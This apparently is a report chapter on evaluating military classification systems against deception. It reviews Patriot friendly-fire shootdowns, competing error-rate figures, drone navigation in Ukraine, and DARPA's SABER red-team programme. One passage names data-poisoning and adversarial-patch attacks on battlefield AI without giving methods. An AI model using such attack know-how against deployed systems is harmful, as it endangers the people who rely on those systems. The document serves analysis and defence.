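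Testers could do this by giving copies of the system the same new radar signals in different orders, with some wrong labels and planted examples, and repeating the five measurements after each update. One copy might learn the new radar but forget an old one. Another might become more confident after learning something false.

An accident in 1991 shows why tests should measure performance over time. A Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. A short test would probably have missed the error. Specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but gave the correction low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer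 that long without restarting it.

The milder version of Haigh's argument is easier to defend. Ten new signals can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so testers can try only a sample, and an opponent will not choose the order at random. A sound learning process can also produce a bad model from bad data. Each new version therefore still needs to be checked against trusted recordings, but Haigh's most urgent cases do not leave time for that.

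In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a write-up of her podcast interview, Haigh accepts that no system is foolproof against an adversary. She considers varied training data the most effective protection. She also thinks armed forces have been slow to monitor whether their actions have the intended effect, which is a serious gap if the system is supposed to learn from those effects.

### From simulation to combat

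The table grades the public evidence by setting. Conditions become more realistic further down, but the measurements become poorer.

| Setting | Published examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trackers and classifiers for false echoes | The false echoes behave as the designers expected |
| Recorded signals | Detectors of unknown transmitters; filters for wrong labels | The opponent cannot respond to the system |
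| Over-the-air trials | Galileo's authenticated position fix under spoofing | A two-hour demonstration of navigation receivers |
| Military exercises | Patriot's identification failures in training | Few published figures, and crews may know what to expect |
| Combat | Patriot in 1991 and 2003; Ukraine | Nobody controls the conditions, and records are incomplete |

Most of the published evidence on detecting false signals comes from the first two settings. Exercises can also be easy tests. *Machine Failing* describes trials of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, in which threats came only from a predictable area and crews could tell a test was about to start when aircraft left the range. Knowing when to expect a false signal makes a crew's job much easier.

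No trial of a complete electronic-warfare system against deliberate deception appears to be public. The nearest official effort is a DARPA programme on attacking battlefield AI. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers usually test data poisoning, misleading patches and similar attacks under well-controlled conditions, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the risks "remain largely unknown". They may be smaller than laboratory results suggest, because distance and weather can spoil an attack, or larger, because an opponent can combine several attacks. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks nobody has fully explored such combinations.

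SABER aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker to improve the defence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month programme of repeated exercises against existing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. GARD mainly produced tools for testing defences, whereas SABER's team is supposed to attack whole systems in realistic surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, limits the work to discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories, and allows attacks on the computer that runs a model. A signal classifier would qualify, but DARPA does not name electronic-warfare systems among the targets.

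BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the programme's 24 months run from that award, it will end in early 2028. It appears to have published no results as of October 2026.

### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computer classifies objects from radar signals, and the investigations show in unusual detail how crews came to trust a wrong classification. However, Patriot is not an electronic-warfare system, and no inquiry found that Iraq had deceived it.

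The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, the Patriot crew fired.

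The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain and left the crew without a full picture of the airspace.

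A missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If 1% of friendly aircraft failed to answer and missiles never answered, there would have been about 45 silent friendly flights for every missile. The missile-defense system then had to tell them apart by flight path, using criteria that the RAF inquiry thought should have been much tighter.

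The crew would probably have spared the Tornado if they had waited. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The RAF inquiry agreed about the crew but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria and the training.

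### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. By then, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders were keeping launchers on standby so that somebody would look again before the system fired. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns but gives his personal views in the paper.

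Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Central Command's public summary did not explain why they were wrong.

Hawley writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to interference between radar signals. *Machine Failing* adds that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks", though it notes that this problem played no part in the Tornado's loss. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries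 were in automatic mode and launched immediately. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

If this explanation is right, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence, because the same interference could have misled all of them. The standby rule also failed, because it delayed the launch but nobody used the delay to check anything new.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, relied partly on unnamed soldiers for his account of that night. His press account, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), reports that operators could open a display showing whether an object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles were launched before anyone opened it. A battery about 100 miles further south had more time. When its radar showed the other F/A-18 in the pair as a missile,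 its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. The next day, officers at the battery involved in the shootdown saw 15 missiles on their screen at once and did nothing, because they no longer trusted the system.

Riggs had seen false tracks in Kuwait before the war. According to an internal Army report he quotes, a battery in Jordan had met the problem earlier, but other units had not heard about it. His account needs some caution because he says in one passage that the Tornado appeared on the battery's screen as a cruise missile, and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. The RAF inquiry established that the symbol was for an anti-radiation missile.

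Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many more objects that were hard to tell apart. The Defense Science Board found that largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly, and it recommended giving operators more control. The Army added oversight and changed its training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

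Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, but nobody was hurt. Of the 2003 cases, this one is the closest to electronic warfare because the pilot misidentified who was operating a radar. The Defense Science Board's public summary describes the incident in one sentence and does not cover what the aircraft's warning equipment displayed.

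### Three error rates from one war

Patriot's error rate in 2003 varies widely with the denominator. The batteries engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Coalition aircrews suffered two losses in 41,000 flights, a risk of about one in 20,000 per flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made 2 million observations, the error rate was one in a million.

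All three figures can be correct, but a seller of the system has reason to prefer the last. None includes the false missiles that crews noticed and ignored, which Riggs puts in the hundreds. *False Alarms and False Targets*, published on the Pentagon's GulfLINK site, lists at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War, not counting the false targets that Patriot detected. Calculating an hourly rate would also require the number of hours that the warning systems were operating.

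The latest friendly-fire case adds little evidence about automation. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026 and that the cause was under investigation. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Neither account attributes the shootdowns to automatic classification.

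### Ukraine

The public evidence from the war in Ukraine on AI that resists decoys and false navigation signals consists mostly of press reports and manufacturers' claims, with almost no measurements. Both sides use these deceptions, so the war ought to be the best source of evidence on them.

Official statements mainly concern programmed systems. The US Air Force has described its updates for Ukraine's F-16s but has not published how well the updated system identifies Russian radars. An F-35 reportedly flagged an unfamiliar Russian missile system in 2022, but the signal was apparently genuine, not a deception. JED mentions reports that Ukrainian forces hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres, but does not explain how.

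Some drones can avoid false navigation signals without recognising them. A drone that finds its position by comparing its camera's view with a stored map does not need satellites, so a false satellite signal cannot send it off course. Fog, darkness or a changed landscape can still cause errors. Software that recognises a target through the camera also avoids the need for satellites in the last part of a flight. Neither method detects a decoy that looks right to the camera, such as a good wooden copy of a rocket launcher.

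The Ukrainian developer's claim about ten drones that attacked without a communications link has similar limits. It is a maker's own claim, and it does not establish how many decoys the drones met or rejected. Even if an independent inspector confirmed that all ten had chosen genuine targets, ten drones would be too few to show high reliability. A system that chooses wrongly 26% of the time would still get all ten independent choices right about 5% of the time.

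### Missing figures

No armed force appears to have published the error rate of an electronic-warfare system in service, its number of false alarms per hour, the share of deceptions it detects, or its results against an opponent who has studied it. Armed forces have good reason to keep this information secret, since a list of failures would show an opponent which deceptions work.

Without these figures, nobody outside the programmes can tell whether cognitive systems resist deception better than programmed ones, or whether a method that works on recorded signals also works in the field. Their absence is not evidence that fielded systems perform badly. The known cases are a biased sample, because a shootdown leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, while a successful deception may leave no trace.

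The armed forces may not have all the figures themselves, because they seldom learn what most signals were. In 2003, they could not always establish the facts even after a fatal accident. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working when the F/A-18 was lost.
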